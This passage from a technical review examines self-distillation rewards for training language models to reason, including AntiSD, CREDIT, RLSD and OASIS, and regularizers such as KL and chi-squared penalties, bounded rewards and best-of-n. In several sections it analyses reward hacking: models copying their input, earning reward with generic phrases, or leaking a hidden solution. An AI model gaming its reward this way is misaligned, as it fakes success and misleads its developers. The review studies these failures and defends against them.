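Many implementations also use a lagged copy of the student as the teacher. This adds a second term to the reward that carries no information about the solution: the log ratio of the lagged copy's token probability to the student's when neither has the hidden context.

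### Penalizing "Wait" and "Maybe"

Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculated the reward for each token in Qwen3-4B's attempts at competition problems. The highest rewards went to words such as "Given", "Assign" and "holds", which a model can easily predict when the solution is in its prompt. The largest penalties went to "Wait", "Let", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", which often begin a check or a new approach. If a model has a 10% chance of writing "Wait" at a given point in its working, but only a 0.1% chance with the solution in its prompt, writing "Wait" there earns a reward of −4.6.

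They then trained five models for 200 steps. Outcome-only training used GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how the answer compares with the model's other attempts at the problem. Plain self-distillation added the PMI reward to this credit with a weight of 0.5. Their method, AntiSD, instead added a bounded reward with the opposite sign. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

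| Model | Before training | Outcome only | With PMI reward | AntiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.6% | 51.3% | 45.9% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.4% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 62.0% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 66.8% |

Adding the PMI reward lowered the accuracy of all five models compared with outcome-only training. Four still ended slightly or moderately above their starting point, so the reward mostly blocked improvement rather than erasing existing ability. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, peaked at step 10, and its training collapsed around step 80, with answers running to the 32,000-token limit.

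### The cap and the entropy gate

Simply reversing the sign would create a new problem. The student wrote the tokens, so the sample contains many that it finds much likelier than the teacher does. Some have a PMI reward below −20, which a plain reversal would turn into a bonus above 20. AntiSD uses the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL divergence, and increases the divergence instead of reducing it. If R is the token's probability with the solution divided by its probability without it, the reward is

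½ log [ 2 / (1 + R) ]

| R | PMI reward | Plain reversal | AntiSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | −13.8 | 13.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 2.3 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −2.3 | −0.85 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | −6.9 | −3.1 |

The bonus for an extremely unlikely token can't exceed ½ log 2, or about 0.35, while the penalty for tokens that the solution strongly favours has no limit.

The second safeguard is an entropy gate. Unlike ordinary distillation, AntiSD pushes student and teacher apart, so it has no natural stopping point. If the teacher becomes nearly certain of every token, most alternatives have probabilities close to zero, and the log ratios mostly reflect numerical limits. AntiSD measures the teacher's median entropy during the first five steps, with its reward off. After that, it turns the reward off whenever entropy falls below 93% of that level and back on once entropy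 recovers. Without the gate, both smaller Qwen models learned faster at first but collapsed near step 90. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did not collapse without the gate, and it reached its highest plateau that way.

Shen and colleagues attribute most of AntiSD's advantage to the change of sign, but their results on Qwen3-4B suggest that the cap matters more. Reversing the sign alone raised the score from 45.9% to 49.5%, while reversal with the cap reached 62.8%. A run with the original sign and a bounded reward would help separate the effects of the sign and the cap. For Qwen3-8B, the paper reports identical scores for plain reversal and plain self-distillation on all five benchmarks. This is almost certainly a reporting error, so the 30.6% may belong to only one of the two methods.

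It's also unclear how much AntiSD depends on the content of the solution. When the researchers removed the teacher's probability from the reward, training collapsed within about 70 steps. But that version reinforced tokens that the student already found likely, so it doesn't rule out that AntiSD works partly by encouraging variety. On one competition, AntiSD led outcome-only training by about 13 points with one attempt per problem, and still by 7–10 points with 32 attempts. A run with an irrelevant solution in the prompt would be a better control.

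### Generic phrases and the CREDIT correction

Shen and colleagues published a second diagnosis in May 2026. In their coding example, "import" and "To solve this problem efficiently" earned about as much reward as the choice of algorithm. Such tokens suggest a competent solution to almost any problem, so they can be informative about the feedback without showing any understanding of this one.

Their method, CREDIT, scores the same answer a second time after replacing the problem with another one, x′, from the training batch. The hidden context stays the same. The new reward is

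u_t − 0.1 × log π(y_t | x′, c, earlier tokens)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the subtraction adds a bonus. A token with a probability of 90% under the unrelated problem gains 0.01, while one with a probability of one in 1,000 gains 0.69. This favours specific wording, much as subtracting a language model's score does in dialogue.

The correction could also reward nonsense, but the loss covers only the teacher's 20 most likely tokens in coding and 100 in the other tasks. This works like a plausibility constraint. Performance was best with weights between 0.05 and 0.1 and fell steadily above that range.

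The evidence that subtraction removes much of the generic reward comes mainly from color-coded individual answers. In the coding example, generic phrases lose most of their credit, "swap" and "contiguous" keep theirs, and "median", which belongs to a wrong algorithm, gets a penalty. But those pictures show subtraction at full weight, while training used only a tenth of that weight.

The table gives average accuracy on four sciences and on a tool-use benchmark. Plain self-distillation here is SDPO, which uses feedback such as correct answers and test results as the hidden context.

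| Model and task | Before training | Outcome only | Self-distillation | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 45.0% | 55.5% | 65.5% | 66.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, science | 28.1% | 52.2% | 64.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 57.5% | 69.7% | 68.0% | 70.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B, tool use | 39.3% | 64.4% | 61.5% | 67.4% |

Self-distillation clearly beat outcome-only training in science. It did slightly worse in tool use, but that test has only 68 tasks and margins of error of 10 points or more. CREDIT's largest gain over self-distillation was in biology with OLMo, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.1%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.1% with self-distillation and 49.8% with CREDIT. The model reached 45% after about 25 steps with CREDIT, 40 with self-distillation and 120 with outcome-only training.

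### Why science and mathematics differ

Part of the difference may come from the training recipes. The science and tool-use runs used a bounded divergence, compared many possible tokens at each position, and used a slowly changing teacher. The math runs added an unbounded reward for only the token the student sampled, and their teacher used the student's current weights. Neither paper tests either recipe on the other recipe's tasks.

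Knowing the hidden answer is also much less useful in competition math, where the student has to learn how to search for it, than on the science questions, which have four options. Qwen3-8B began at 25.8% in biology, about the score for guessing. If all eight attempts at a question choose the same wrong option, outcome-only training gets no signal from them, but a hidden answer still identifies the right one. Outcome-only training raised the biology score to only 29.4%, while self-distillation raised it to 51.8%.

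Self-distillation also kept answers short in the coding experiment, whereas they more than doubled in length under outcome-only training. Short answers work well when the model can answer directly, but they are a handicap when it needs to try several approaches.

In coding, both signs of the reward have beaten outcome-only training. AntiSD raised Qwen3-8B's score from 40.4% to 41.6% on one set of simpler programming tasks and from 61.0% to 63.3% on another. The two papers used different benchmarks, and the AntiSD test didn't include plain self-distillation.

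Later evidence also weakens the explanation based on "Wait". In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to math problems and then tested it with extended thinking switched on. Training on short, direct answers improved the model, while training on long thinking answers made it worse. The hidden solutions made words such as "wait", "but" and "check" less likely in both kinds of answer, so a penalty on those words doesn't predict whether training will help, though it may still do harm in long answers. Relaxing the loss on those words barely changed how often the trained model used them.

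### Leaking the hidden solution

A student can also learn to behave as if the hidden solution were in its own prompt. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer in which a trained model does a calculation and then writes, "But wait, the reference solution says 'No'", although its prompt contained no reference solution. Mentions of a solution the model couldn't see became more common throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

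Yang and colleagues explain this with a decomposition of the training loss. Averaged over the solutions c that the teacher might see,

average KL( teacher with c ‖ student ) = KL( average teacher ‖ student ) + I( next token; c )

The last term is the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution, given the problem and the answer so far. The student can't reduce it. Suppose a problem has two equally common solutions, one starting with "Let" and the other with "Assume", and the teacher always follows the one in its prompt. The best possible student writes each word half the time, which leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. In the experiments, the divergence dropped briefly and then stayed near its starting level. With a separate teacher that had no hidden information, the divergence fell steadily.

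They argue that each solution pulls the student in its own direction, and that these pulls accumulate even though they average to zero. But phrases like "the reference solution says" have a simpler explanation. The teacher always has a reference in its prompt, so it may use such phrases whichever solution it sees. The average teacher would then use them too. The decomposition treats the average teacher as the ideal target, so a student that matched it perfectly would still mention a solution it had never seen.

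The decomposition applies to forward KL. Forward KL makes the problem worse because it lacks reverse KL's protection against tokens that the student rarely writes. Yang and colleagues also tried training only on the teacher's most likely token, which caused the most leakage, and only on the student's most likely token, which caused the least. Leakage increased over time in every version.

### Using the ratio only for the size of an update

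Their alternative, RLSD, lets the correctness of the final answer decide whether to reinforce or discourage each token. The log ratio only adjusts by how much. If A is the answer's outcome-based advantage and R is again the probability ratio, a token's credit is

A × [ 1 − λ + λ × clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) ]

where clip limits w to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. For a correct answer, w = R, so tokens that the hidden information supports get more credit. For a wrong one, w = 1/R, so tokens that the hidden information makes less likely get more of the blame. "Wait" in a correct answer still earns positive credit, though less than other tokens.

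RLSD did best on five benchmarks that combine images with reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 51.5% before training, 53.9% after outcome-only training and 56.2% with RLSD. Ordinary self-distillation reached 52.5%, but it used a learning rate ten times as high and full reasoning traces from a much larger model, while RLSD used only final answers. A simple combination of outcome-only training and self-distillation scored 52.9%, which is below outcome-only training alone, as in the AntiSD experiments.

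RLSD's 2.3-point gain is surprising given how little the ratio could affect training. The weight λ started at 0.5, so the ratio could change a token's credit by at most 10%. λ fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, after which the method was identical to outcome-only training. Without repeated runs, it's hard to know how much of the gain came from the ratio.

RLSD could leak hidden information into the direction of its updates, though the leakage should be much weaker than in ordinary self-distillation. Yang and colleagues present a proof that it can't, but the proof shows only that the ratio never reverses the sign of a token's credit. An update combines the gradients of many tokens, and weighting them differently changes its overall direction.

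### Which hidden information is safe

The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, August 2026) borrows a rule from robotics that hidden information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from the inputs it will have when deployed. For example, a self-driving car with only a camera can learn from a teacher that has an exact map of the scene, because the images reveal most of the same layout. By this rule, final answers and worked solutions are the riskiest, while plans, hints, critiques of the student's errors and test results are safer.

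The studies Robert and Qader cite offer some support. In one, a critique that corrected only the wrong steps beat a reference solution by 5.3 points. In another, the score was 71.3% with hints, 63.0% with no hidden information and 59.5% with the final answer, but that study used a stronger model as the teacher. The rule doesn't fit the CREDIT experiments well. The hidden information in science was only the correct answer, yet self-distillation still beat outcome-only training by 10 to 12 points. Robert and Qader say their ranking is only partly supported and that no study has compared all these kinds of information under self-distillation.

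Zhang and colleagues came closer in September. They wrote six versions of the hidden reference for each of 5,319 math problems, all ending in the same answer, and added two controls. The table shows how much each raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy after 100 steps of training on short answers.

| Hidden reference | Average length in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 |
| Answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.7 |
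| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.4 |
| Central idea | 76 | 2.2 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.8 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.5 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

Most of the gain required no reference. The teacher had extended thinking switched on and the student did not, so the student could learn from that difference alone. The polished solution added 1.3 points over no reference, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. Using only the answer as the reference did no harm. But all six versions reveal the answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a hint that withholds it would be safer.

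A full trace helped SmolLM3-3B at step 50, by 2 points over no reference, but by step 100 the model had fallen below its starting accuracy with or without a reference. Students trained on long thinking answers lost accuracy with the same references that had accompanied gains in other runs. The two sets of runs differed in thinking mode, answer length and the share of the answer covered by the loss, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

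The student's own answer may matter more than the reference. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, cut off a model's answers partway through and let it continue with or without the reference solution. When the original answer had failed, Qwen3-1.7B reached a correct answer 37% of the time without the solution and 77% with it. When the original answer had been correct, it did so 95% of the time without the solution and 99% with it. The teacher's advantage is therefore mostly on failed answers, where it depends most on information the student won't have. In ordinary self-distillation, about 70% of the training answers never reached a correct result.

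The method, OASIS, trains only on answers that reach the correct result. The hidden context is usually another of the student's attempts, one that did not reach the correct result. The table shows the average gain over the untrained model on three math competitions.

| Model | Ordinary self-distillation | OASIS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |
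| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 points | 3.2 points |

An unsuccessful attempt can evidently work as well as a reference solution if the student's answer is already sound. But OASIS generates 16 times as many answers per training step and selects the shortest correct one. Hossain and colleagues note that most failed answers hit the length limit and so contain no example of how to finish. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner.

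### Reward hacking or a wrong target

Reward hacking involves a rising reward, but self-distillation can do harm without one. The PMI reward can't exceed zero when averaged over the student's own samples. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, leakage grew while the student's divergence from the teacher hardly changed.

The loss of "Wait" is better explained by a wrong target. A solution in the prompt makes doubt less likely, so the reward would still penalize it even with perfect probabilities and a perfect optimizer. Shen, Cheng and colleagues claim that adding the PMI reward leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged, because the intermediate terms cancel. That result requires the total reward added to be the same for every answer, but here the total is PMI(y; c | x), which varies between answers.

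The target becomes even narrower when there are several possible solutions, because the PMI reward corresponds to reverse KL, which favors a student that follows the geometric mean of the teacher's predictions across solutions. Suppose the teacher writes "Wait" 10% of the time with one solution in its prompt and 0.001% of the time with another. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, but the geometric mean is about 0.1%. A single solution that makes "Wait" very unlikely can therefore nearly eliminate it from the student's output.

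A wrong target can even improve the headline score. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

The reward for generic phrases looks more like hacking, since a student could get it without solving the problem. Confirming this would take an experiment in which the total PMI reward rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell, and none of these papers reports both. AntiSD is more exposed to hacking than ordinary self-distillation because it still rewards disagreement with the teacher however far apart the two become. Only the gate and the outcome reward can stop the student from moving further away.

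## Which regularizers stop which exploits

A regularizer is any term or rule that holds an optimizer back from the highest-scoring text. Some limit how far a policy can move from a reference model. Others limit the reward, tie the policy to real text, or restrict how many candidates the optimizer can compare. Few researchers have tested them on log-ratio rewards. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a separately trained reward model, so it applies to log ratios only where the two kinds of reward share the relevant property.

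### The KL penalty and heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits the average log ratio of the policy to the reference. A policy can therefore make a few texts enormously more likely at little cost, as long as they stay uncommon. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens if those few texts have enormous rewards. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very high value falls more slowly than any exponential:

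e^(at) × P(reward > t) → ∞ for every a > 0

They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The proof raises the total probability of all texts with a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, at a KL cost of about

(c/t) × log [ (c/t) / P(reward > t) ]

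Suppose P(reward > t) = 1/t³ under the base model, and the policy writes texts above the threshold t with probability c/t, where c = 10. With t = 1,000, it writes them 1% of the time, and the KL penalty is about 0.16. With t = 1,000,000, it writes them once in 100,000 samples, and the penalty falls to about 0.0003. If true quality is light-tailed, it hardly changes, because the policy has hardly changed.

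Whether a log-ratio reward can have this problem depends on the penalty's reference model. If the reference is the denominator q, it can't. Splitting the average reward into two divergences gives

E_π[ log(p/q) ] = KL(π ‖ q) − KL(π ‖ p) ≤ KL(π ‖ q)

The average reward cannot exceed the KL divergence, so an average reward of 10 requires a divergence of at least 10. The same bound applies to implicit rewards when the KL penalty uses the same reference model as the ratio.

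If the reference is the numerator, as in the three-reply example, there is no such guarantee. With exact probabilities, no reply can score above −log p(x), and a reward with an upper limit isn't heavy-tailed. Using separate networks removes that limit, and length could then produce a heavy tail. For example, if the log ratio grows by 0.05 per token and output lengths follow a power law, the total log ratio also follows a power law. Real systems cut off long outputs, but Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a power law up to very large values.

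However, a light tail does not by itself prevent hacking. The backward score has an upper limit for any given message, but it still produced chatbots that repeated the message. A second theorem shows that true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. Copying violates independence because the replies with the largest errors add nothing.

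One of the paper's examples shows why independence matters. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only answers with quality between −1 and 1 have any error, which averages zero at every level. Strong selection then picks mediocre answers that got lucky, because they greatly outnumber excellent ones. Average quality approaches 1 instead of rising without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the best of the mediocre answers need the least luck.)

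Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two learned reward models. The rewards of 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and an adversarial search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. If 1% of answers had used the best text from the search, the KL divergence would have risen by about 13 and the average reward by less than 0.03. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does, since errors in practice probably depend on quality.

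For log-ratio rewards, the clearest evidence on the KL penalty concerns answer length. Multiplying the reward by λ is the same as lowering the KL coefficient to 1/λ, so the longer answers in the extrapolation experiments were also an effect of a weaker penalty.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, object that KL penalties restrict wording too tightly. Their alternative charges an answer for its distance from ordinary answers inside the reward model's internal representation:

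distance² = (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)

Here h represents the answer, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of answers from before reinforcement learning. An unusual wording of an ordinary answer could then receive only a small penalty. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers were outliers on this measure, and adding the penalty improved win rates judged by GPT-4. The experiments used reward models trained to have a suitable representation, which a log ratio doesn't provide.

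### Charging for the ratio itself

A chi-squared penalty averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − 1

Each time a policy generates a text that it has made 1,000 times more likely, that text adds 6.9 to the KL average and 1,000 to the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.16 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and the one with a KL divergence of 0.0003 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. In general, a policy can't raise its average reward by more than σ√χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference. A chi-squared penalty therefore works even for heavy-tailed rewards, if their variance is finite.

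Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true reward. Suppose the measured and true rewards have a correlation of ρ under the starting policy. If G is the gain in measured reward, in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ G − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ]

also in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a measured gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing. The largest possible measured gain at χ² = 1 is 1, so the policy must use its divergence efficiently to get any guarantee.

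Tests of the penalty used a small learned reward model as the reward to optimize and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. The difference between them was smaller than the variation among the KL runs, although chi-squared gave steadier results and worked over a wider range of strengths. For chatbots, it makes no difference whether the penalty compares individual actions or the situations they lead to. For agents that act over many turns, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it should compare the situations, because a small change in behavior can lead to very different ones.

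The same idea changes the implicit reward in preference training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines the KL and χ² penalties in a variant of DPO called χPO. If z is the ratio of a text's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, DPO's implicit reward is β log z and χPO's is β(z + log z). With true rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets the best policy multiply a text's probability by up to about 22,000. With the combined penalty, the limit is around 11, up to a constant factor.

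They illustrate the benefit with a safe answer that has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference model's output. There are also two rare answers, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0, and everything else has a reward of 0. The preference data may include neither rare answer, so training can mistake one for the other. If it does, and each has a probability of 0.5% under the reference model, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the bad answer 60% of the time under KL and 3% of the time under the combined penalty. The safe answer's share is 93% under the combined penalty, but under KL no β raises it above about 83%.

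The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the preference data. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out that developers often use data from other models. They prove that a single misleading comparison can then make χPO fail at any β up to one third.

None of these experiments used a PMI reward, but the three-reply example gives a prediction. Suppose a chatbot can write only the dull reply, the specific reply and the 100,000 garbled ones, in the same proportions as before. With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the best policy is

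π(y) = π_ref(y) × [ 1 + (r(y) − average r) / β ]

as long as no probability falls below zero. The average is over samples from the reference. Probabilities now grow linearly with the reward, while under KL they grow exponentially. The share of specific replies peaks at 56%, compared with 31% under KL, and they are the most common kind for β between 0.71 and 2.06. Under KL, that never happened.

With a chi-squared penalty, 44% of replies are still garbled at the peak. Garbled replies already make up 8% of the reference output, so they can reach 44% without any one of them becoming more than about six times as likely. The penalty is much better at stopping a single rare text than a large group of rare texts.

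Copying is closer to the single-text case. In the earlier example, repeating the message scored 15.2 more than the specific reply but was 20 times less likely under the reference. Always repeating the message adds only 3.0 to the KL divergence compared with always giving the specific reply, so copying still scores higher after the KL penalty for any β below about 5. It adds about 475 to half the chi-squared divergence, so copying scores higher after that penalty only for β below about 0.03.

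The penalty is harder to use on long texts. If a policy's log ratio to the reference averages 0.05 per token, the ratio is about 150 for a 100-token answer and nearly 500 million for a 400-token answer. A penalty on whole texts would strongly discourage long answers, including good ones, and a few samples would dominate any estimate of it.

### Bounding the reward

Another approach is to leave the policy free but make extreme rewards worth little more than good ones. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference As Reward (PAR). It replaces the reward r with

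σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward for a reference answer to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The new reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that an annotator would prefer the policy's answer. It can't exceed 1, and it rises fastest when the two answers are equally good. Averaging over ten reference answers worked about as well as using one, but using none was much worse.

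The experiments trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a policy-gradient method that also trains a second network to predict rewards. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the model before reinforcement learning. The "best checkpoint" is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set, so PAR's final model can score slightly higher than its best checkpoint in the table.

| Method | Final win rate | Final answer length | Win rate at best checkpoint |
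|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | – |
| Original reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 70.5% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 72.2% |
| WARM (average of five reward models) | 60.7% | 1,073 | 70.0% |
| Rescaling between lowest and highest rewards | 67.0% | 1,159 | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 69.4% |

PAR kept the model good for longer than ordinary training did, which helps when a developer can't tell when to stop. It didn't produce a better model than ordinary training stopped at the right moment. During a second pass through the data, the model stayed good with PAR but got worse with WARM or rescaling.

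Clipping failed even though it also limits the reward, probably in part because its limits were set one standard deviation above and below the running average reward, so they rose as rewards did. The training algorithm also matters. Fu and colleagues saw no hacking with GRPO, which has no value network, even when they used the original reward.

When the original reward is a log probability ratio, PAR changes it to R / (R + R_ref), where R is the reply's probability ratio and R_ref is the reference reply's. In the three-reply example, with the dull reply as the reference, the reward is 0.5 for the dull reply, 0.98 for the specific one and 0.998 for a garbled one. The garbled reply's advantage over the specific one falls from 2.3 to 0.02. With a KL penalty as well, the share of specific replies peaks at 61%, near β = 0.09.

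The result depends heavily on the reference reply. When the specific reply is the reference, it earns only 0.5 while a garbled reply earns 0.91, and the share of specific replies peaks at 26%. This is worse than using the original PMI reward. A bound helps only if the reward flattens out below the level where the exploits begin.

Three earlier experiments, which used rewards built from log ratios or the probabilities in them, support this. DIALOGPT's backward reward and LinkedIn's reward both had upper limits that were too high to stop the exploits. AntiSD's tight cap on the bonus for unlikely tokens improved accuracy.

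### Adding a likelihood term

A log ratio can improve while the probability in its numerator falls. Adding a term for ordinary likelihood works against this. Speech recognition, where researchers also train on a log ratio, offers a precedent. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) describes a recognizer trained to maximize

log [ P(w) p(a | w) / Σ_w′ P(w′) p(a | w′) ]

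where a is the recorded audio, w is its correct transcript, and the sum covers possible transcripts. Apart from the fixed term log P(w), this is log p(a | w) − log p(a), the PMI of audio and transcript. The field calls it maximum mutual information (MMI), the name that Li and colleagues used for their chatbot objective. *Continual learning using lattice-free MMI for speech recognition* (2021) writes the same objective as a difference between two log-probabilities, one from a "numerator" graph for the correct transcript and one from a "denominator" graph for all word sequences.

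Here the optimizer changes the recognizer while the recordings and transcripts stay fixed, so it can't invent strange text. But multiplying p(a | w) by the same factor for every transcript leaves the objective unchanged, so the objective doesn't constrain the audio's own probability. The same freedom exists in DPO. The recognizer can also overfit by becoming extremely confident about its training recordings.

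The tutorial *Lattice Free Maximum Mutual Information (LF-MMI)* says training usually needs protection against overfitting. It recommends penalizing large network outputs and adding a cross-entropy term, which rewards the network for assigning a high probability to the correct speech sound in each short slice of audio. The 2016 recognizer also used cross-entropy this way.

This kind of log-ratio training can work very well. *Purely Sequence-Trained Neural Networks for ASR Based on Lattice-Free MMI* (Povey, Peddinti et al., 2016) reports about 11.5% fewer word errors than with cross-entropy alone, on five tasks with 100 to 2,100 hours of training audio. That comparison measures the benefit of the log-ratio objective, not the benefit of adding a cross-entropy term to it.

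In preference training, the corresponding loss is

L_DPO − α log π(y_w | x)

where y_w is the chosen answer. This is often called DPO+SFT, after supervised fine-tuning. In the earlier DPO example, outcome B had a lower loss than outcome A even though it made the chosen answer less likely. With the added term, A has the lower loss once α passes about 0.06 at β = 1, or 0.07 at β = 0.1. A small weight is therefore enough to make the better outcome preferable.

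The added term protects only answers that annotators chose. Rashidinejad and Tian construct two cases that show the difference this makes. In the first, a bad answer appears in one comparison and wins by luck. They prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO can fail here, but their proof doesn't cover DPO+SFT. In the second, the starting model is already ideal, but a good answer loses its few comparisons by luck. DPO+SFT fails along with the others, losing more than 0.1 of true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues show that DPO+SFT also fails in their example, where neither rare answer appears in the data.

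The likelihood term is also weak against new bad text. If a chatbot replaces a share g of its human-like replies with garbled ones, the log-probability of real human replies falls by only −log(1 − g), which is 0.05 when g is 5%. If human-like replies get a PMI reward of 4.6 and garbled ones get 6.9, a likelihood term with a weight of 1 leaves 57% of the output garbled. Removing all of the garbled text takes a weight of about 2.3. Copying gets a reward 15.2 higher than a specific reply does, so a weight of 1 leaves 93% of the output as copies.

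### Limiting the search

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This can't make any text more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model, however large its reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so a log ratio of 20 has the same effect as a log ratio of 7 if either would rank first.

Searching more candidates still leads to hacking eventually. In the three-reply example, the share of specific replies peaks at 41% with n = 6 or 7, and 72% of the selected replies are garbled with n = 16. The table compares the best result for each method in this example.

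| Method | Best setting | Dull | Specific | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 2.2 | 26% | 31% | 44% |
| Best-of-n | n = 7 | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 1.08 | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Bounded reward (dull reference) and KL penalty | β = 0.09 | 1% | 61% | 37% |

The plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding would do better than all four, because it removes garbled replies before any rewards are compared. Choosing any of the settings in the table also requires knowing which replies are good.

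Khalaf and colleagues try to choose the setting from a limited number of true scores. They mainly use soft best-of-n, which picks each of the n candidates with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. They call this hedging because the method doesn't always pick the highest-scoring candidate.

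The HedgeTune algorithm takes a set of answers with both measured and true rewards. For soft best-of-n, it finds the λ at which the two rewards are no longer correlated among the selected answers. True quality rises with more selection up to that point and falls beyond it. HedgeTune can also choose n for ordinary best-of-n, or tune a variant that draws n from a Poisson distribution. This variant closely approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

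A synthetic test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the measured reward misleading for only the top 5%. Tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. When hacking appeared, tuning found the peak in true reward. When the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best choice was to ignore the small model and sample from the reference model.

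All these results come from learned reward models, and HedgeTune only works if the developer can measure true quality. The most relevant evidence for log ratios still comes from DIALOGPT, where choosing the best of 16 replies by the backward score gave useful answers, but training on that score produced a model that repeated its input.

### Cautious training before reinforcement learning

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026) that a more cautious first round of training made reward hacking more damaging in a later round. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on a fixed set of preferences at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher β should keep the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on GSM8K math problems, using the average score from three learned reward models, and tracked its accuracy as the true reward.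 Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The design doesn't support the conclusion. The second stage also penalized moving away from the DPO model, in proportion to the same β. The three runs therefore differed in both stages, and either difference could have caused the result. The paper gives one damage figure per β, with no margin of error. Three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six, so the reported significance of p < 0.05 can't be right.

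A more serious problem is that the damage measure depends on the zero point of the learned reward, which is arbitrary. The measure divides each reward by the size of its starting value, subtracts the true result from the measured one, and adds up only the positive differences. Adding a constant to every score would therefore change the calculated damage without changing training.

Dividing by a starting value near zero can also produce enormous numbers. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached −3 million. The formula would give that value if the model got none of the first batch right and about 36% of a later one. The difference was negative for most of training in all three runs. By the paper's definition, this means the measured reward did worse than accuracy, relative to where each began, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret the negative values as the reward models overestimating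 performance.

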